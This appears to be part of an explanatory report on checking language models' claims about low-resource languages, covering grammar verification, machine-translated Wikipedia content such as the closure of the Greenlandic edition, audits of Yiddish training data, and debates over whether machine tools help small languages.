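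Researchers disagree about how deep this ability goes. Yang and colleagues cite *Large linguistic models* (2025), by Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes, among studies that find models can reason explicitly about grammar. They cite *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2025), by Aycock, Stap and colleagues, for the view that this understanding may be limited.

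The two views are compatible, because these studies set different tasks. A grammar book can improve a model's translations even if the model doesn't understand the explanations, since the book also contains hundreds of translated sentences to imitate. Grambank's questions are a better test of whether a model can use the explanations. On these questions, the explanatory text helped more than the examples did, but the model still confused adverbs with auxiliaries and case with agreement.

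### Checking a claimed rule

Yang and colleagues warn that a system like theirs produces answers far more easily than people can validate them, a problem they call "validation asymmetry". A fixed procedure makes checking quicker and less dependent on the model's own account. For example, if a chatbot says that Ganda, a Bantu language of Uganda, has no definite article, a reader can work through the check with just Grambank's examples from a 1902 grammar.

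1. Find the passage. The checker should search the grammar itself, not only the passages that the model quotes, and note the edition and page. Looking under "article" or "noun" may not be enough. In Ganda, the evidence involves numerals, so a reader who skipped that part of the book might wrongly accept the claim.

2. Match the terminology. Before reading, the checker should write down what would count as an article, for example a marker that can show definiteness without pointing to a place. The grammar may describe such a marker under another name, as the Japhug grammar does with its object participles. If the author's term differs from the model's, as with the Papuan Malay adverbs, the checker should record both terms and the reason for preferring one.

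3. Test the rule on examples. *Entebe e-biri* means "the two chairs", and *entebe biri* means "two chairs". The only difference in form is *e-*, so these phrases contradict the chatbot's claim. The checker should also see which word carries the marker. Here it is the numeral, not the noun. The same step would have exposed the mistake about Chácobo *=wa*.

4. Search for counterexamples. It would be easy to replace the chatbot's claim with "Ganda has a definite article", but that is misleading too. The 1902 grammar describes the marker only with numerals below five that modify a noun. Elsewhere, Ganda does not mark definiteness. A learner who heard only that the language has an article would try to use it in far too many places, so the corrected rule has to include the restriction.

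5. Allow "unknown". If the grammar had no phrases with numerals and never discussed definiteness, the checker could not conclude that Ganda lacks an article. "Absent" is a reasonable verdict only if the grammar is thorough enough that its author would probably have mentioned one. In other cases the checker should write "not known" and say what is missing, so that a fieldworker knows what to ask. For a rule whose only source dates from 1902, that would include asking speakers whether they still distinguish *entebe e-biri* from *entebe biri*.

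## Greenlandic Wikipedia: errors inside the reference data

Checking a claim against a source works only if the source records what speakers say. Hardly any Greenlanders had written for the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, though for about twenty years it looked like such a source.

### An encyclopedia without speakers

Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers. Around 2021 Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language in Copenhagen, took over its Wikipedia, which then had about 1,500 articles, and began by deleting almost everything. Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review in September 2025 that Wehr had found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all the articles, and that a growing number of contributors seemed to be pasting in text from machine translators.

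The articles contained basic grammatical mistakes, meaningless words, and random strings of letters where a translator had apparently found no Greenlandic equivalent. One gave Canada a population of 41, an error that no dictionary or analyser would catch. The contributors did not know Greenlandic, so they could not see the language mistakes.

On 12 September 2025 Wikimedia's Language Committee, which decides on new and closing language editions, agreed to close the Greenlandic one. In its comment, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee described most articles as short or unintelligible. Machine-made text, first from experimental Greenlandic translation tools and later from tools such as Google Translate, was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language, and only one active administrator was left to find and delete it. The committee also chose closure because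 only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, the edition had hardly grown in five years, and people in Greenland seemed to dislike the project.

Neither account gives an estimate of how much of the edition is machine-made. The committee's description, "short or unintelligible", can't be used to work this out, because a short article may be correct and a person with a dictionary can also write nonsense.

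The committee wanted any remaining content moved to the Incubator, where Wikimedia develops trial editions. An edition can return from there if speakers want it. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that an edition in Nawat, a language of El Salvador, became official in January 2026 after 16 years in the Incubator. It was dormant for many of those years, until a group revived it by recruiting and training contributors.

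English Wikipedia banned articles written by language models in March 2026, but it still allows machine translation from other editions. Its rules don't apply to the smaller editions, which need their own people to write and enforce rules.

### From a translator's mistake to a model's answer

A mistake in a small Wikipedia can come back as a model's answer. With Tolmic, the imaginary language, the loop would work like this:

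1. A contributor who knows no Tolmic has a program translate an English article about houseboats. The program has no Tolmic word for "houseboat" and produces *dorvik*.
2. The contributor publishes the article. With few Tolmic speakers reading the site, the word may stay there for years.
3. A company collects web pages to train a model. A program guesses the language of each page and puts the houseboat article with the other Tolmic text. It tests which language a page resembles, and does not test whether the words exist.
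4. The model learns from the collection. If several articles have copied *dorvik* by then, it appears more often than many real Tolmic words.
5. Another contributor asks the new model for the Tolmic word for "houseboat", gets *dorvik*, and publishes it again.

The fourth step can make the error harder to detect. Asking a model the same question twice may expose a word that it invents afresh each time, but a model trained on twenty articles containing *dorvik* will probably repeat it. Errors can also enter the loop through books, such as the Plains Cree volumes on Amazon.

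### Measurements of machine-made text

According to Judah's report, volunteers working on Wikipedia in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine audited the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

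Page histories give a more reliable but narrower count of likely automated articles. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), a study of how 20 Wikipedias describe the same concepts, checked 889 articles for signs of automation. It flagged an article if someone had created it with Wikipedia's translation tool, if the creator's username ended in "bot", or if most of its recent editors had such usernames. It flagged 13.3% of articles overall and 41.5% in Swahili (44 of 106), while most European editions were at or below 7%.

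These flags miss text that a contributor translated elsewhere and pasted in, the practice Wehr described. They also mark good articles, because a fluent editor may have corrected the tool's draft, and a bot can fill in a sentence that a speaker wrote. The 106 Swahili articles cover concepts that the researchers chose, such as "temple" and "electricity", so the figure does not describe the whole edition.

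Yiddish has about a million speakers and a large printed literature, but little genuine text online. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) audited the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used training collection of web pages in 101 languages, and counted directly what it contained. They looked for sites whose Yiddish page seemed to be one of many automatically generated versions, ran a second language-identification program over the collection, and inspected hundreds of sites and sample pages by hand.

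| Pages labelled Yiddish in mC4 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% |
| Machine-translated | 42,765 | 29.8% |
| Hebrew, wrongly labelled | 31,485 | 21.9% |
| Other | 8,871 | 6.2% |

The machine-translated share is a minimum. Without the Hebrew and the unsorted remainder, it rises to 41%.

It is less clear that web text in small languages is always worse, or that it is getting worse. In *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), annotators marked 28% of the Asturian web samples and 2% of the German ones as unnatural, but also 25% of the Chinese and none of the Bengali. Text from the newer web crawls was about half as likely to look unnatural as text from the older ones. However, people can also write unnatural text, and annotators could miss fluent text from a recent model.

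### Do models repeat it?

Katz and colleagues also looked for effects of such text on a model. Yiddish is a Germanic language with many everyday words from Hebrew and Aramaic, and machine translations contain far fewer of them than native writing does. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, translate 5,287 sentences from English into Yiddish. They compared it with MameLoshnLM, the same model after further training on 915 million words of selected Yiddish, along with some English.

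| Yiddish text | Words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin |
|---|---|
| Web pages from native sources | 10.2% |
| Machine-translated web pages | 3.6% |
| Native versions of the test sentences | 6.2% |
| MameLoshnLM's translations | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's translations | 1.6% |

The first two rows cover different texts from the last three, so Llama's 1.6% is best compared with the 6.2% in the native versions. For "family" and "face", for example, Llama often used a Germanic word where the native text had one of Hebrew origin. The Germanic words are real and the result was usually understandable, but a learner who relied on the model would get a distorted idea of which words Yiddish speakers use.

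The researchers conclude that Llama reproduces a fault of its "likely training data". That is plausible, but they did not trace the fault to particular pages. Llama has presumably learned far more German than Yiddish, and carrying over German habits would produce much the same fault even if all its Yiddish text were genuine. MameLoshnLM's improvement does not show which explanation is right, because its extra training supplied both more and better Yiddish. A clearer test would be to train two copies of one model, one on native text and the other on an equal amount of machine-translated text.

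Machine-translated text can also help a model. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a small model trained on high-quality English web pages translated into nine languages. The model matched or beat models such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma on reasoning tasks in those languages. Adding a small part of the translated text to a model's training produced the best results at the time on understanding and reasoning tasks in Swahili and Welsh.

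The two findings are compatible because a reasoning test measures whether a model picks the right answer, and a model can do that in Welsh without using the words a Welsh speaker would choose. Even a standard translation score may miss the difference. Katz and colleagues found that COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, correlated only weakly (0.23) with whether a translation kept the Hebrew-origin words.

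ChatGPT's errors in Inuktitut have been reported but not measured. Ali Mehdi, whose company Heritage Lab makes language tools in Nunavik, says that ChatGPT answers Inuktitut questions in "gibberish". Baker (2026), in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*, quotes him as blaming the use of Inuit data without consent or consultation. That is a separate grievance and does not explain the gibberish, which could result from too little text, faulty text or both.

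### When two sources are really one

The loop matters most when an editor searches the web for a word that the dictionary lacks, which happens often with small dictionaries. Until someone publishes *dorvik*, a search finds nothing and the verdict is "not found". Once the houseboat article is online, the same search finds it, and the article seems to be evidence for the word. A chatbot that searches the web can make the same mistake and cite the article as evidence.

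Machine text published online can make a web search much less useful for checking whether a word is real. Suppose a Tolmic word from a chatbot has a 0.30 chance of being real, and a web search finds 60% of real words. If the search finds only 2% of invented words, a match raises the probability that the word is real to 0.93. If contributors have published enough machine text for the search to find 20% of invented words, a match raises it only to 0.56. These rates are made up, and none of the studies measures them for a real language.

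A second match adds nothing if it copies the first. If a vocabulary site took *dorvik* from the houseboat article, the editor has found two pages but only one source. Good sources can also depend on each other. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, an article on language inequality, cites the 2025 MIT report for its account of the Wikipedia case, so it cannot confirm that report. The Language Committee and Judah both put the number of Greenlandic contributors at one or two, but the committee may well have got its figure from Wehr, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent counts would be. Someone else could check the figure using the edition's page histories.

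### Testing whether a source is independent

A recording or field notes from a named speaker, with a place and date, are the best evidence that a word did not come from a model. The name needs checking, since the Cree adjectives book had a named author whom nobody could find. An editor can look for the person at a university, school or archive, or ask other teachers of the language.

Checking when a text was written is quicker. *TSM-Bench* (2026), a test of programs that detect machine-written Wikipedia text, needed human-written passages. It used only text from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, excluded everything that bots had edited, and required at least one reference in each passage.

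That cut-off is too late for many small languages. Experimental translators produced the first machine-made articles in Greenlandic, and mC4, which contains machine-translated Yiddish, dates from 2021. A safer cut-off is the date of the first translation program for the language, however bad the program was. But older sources may contain more words that have gone out of use.

The editor should also trace each source to an edition that other people can consult. For a book, this means finding the publisher, year and page, then checking what the book cites. For a Wikipedia article, the page history shows who added the word, when, and sometimes with what tool. If two sources trace back to the same article, they count as one source. If a source traces back to a page with no author or date, the editor should not count that page as support.

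Community review can make a machine-made draft useful if the reviewers know the language and can reject what they read. Before relying on a statement that "the community" approved a text, an editor needs to know who read it and whether they checked individual words or only the general sense.

A source that fails these tests may still be right, so *dorvik* stays marked "not found" until a speaker or another source confirms or rules out the word.

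### Inari Saami and the case for machine help

Inari Saami has a few hundred speakers in northern Finland, fewer than a hundredth as many as Greenlandic. Its Wikipedia opened in 2020 and has about 6,800 articles and 14 active users, who know the language and can correct each other. According to Judah, a fluent speaker copy-edits every article. The Greenlandic Wikipedia had one administrator, who deleted strangers' mistakes. The contrast suggests that the quality of a small edition depends less on how many speakers the language has than on whether some of them take part.

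An article from such an edition is much better evidence that a word is in use, though not conclusive. An encyclopedia covers subjects that speakers may rarely have discussed in the language, so its editors may have to coin terms. A lexicographer would still want to check whether anyone outside Wikipedia uses them.

Supporters of machine help argue that small languages cannot wait for enough volunteers to appear. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on generating Wikipedia content automatically, concludes that communities with few articles "would clearly benefit greatly" from writing tools. Only 12 of the studies it reviewed went beyond English, so the evidence for small languages is thin. Robin Anawak, a researcher in Iqaluit who is building an Inuktitut translation tool, told Baker that AI has enormous potential to help people learn the language and use the internet in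 it. Anawak also sees some urgency because Indigenous languages are in decline. Survey figures in the same report show that younger Inuit were less likely to speak Inuktitut very well in 2022 than in 2017.

Mehdi criticises ChatGPT's Inuktitut, but Heritage Lab has made its own Inuktitut translation tool, working with community members to keep it accurate. The disagreement is therefore more about who controls the data and who checks the output than about whether to use machines.

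Whether a machine-translated draft helps an editor also depends on how well the tool handles the language. *The Serendipity of Claude AI* (2025) tested Claude's translations from French into the national languages of Mali. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. On one story, Claude scored 43.1 in Bambara, 0.8 in Bomu and 1.5 in Bozo. A Bambara editor might save time by correcting such a draft, but a Bomu editor would probably do better to start from scratch.
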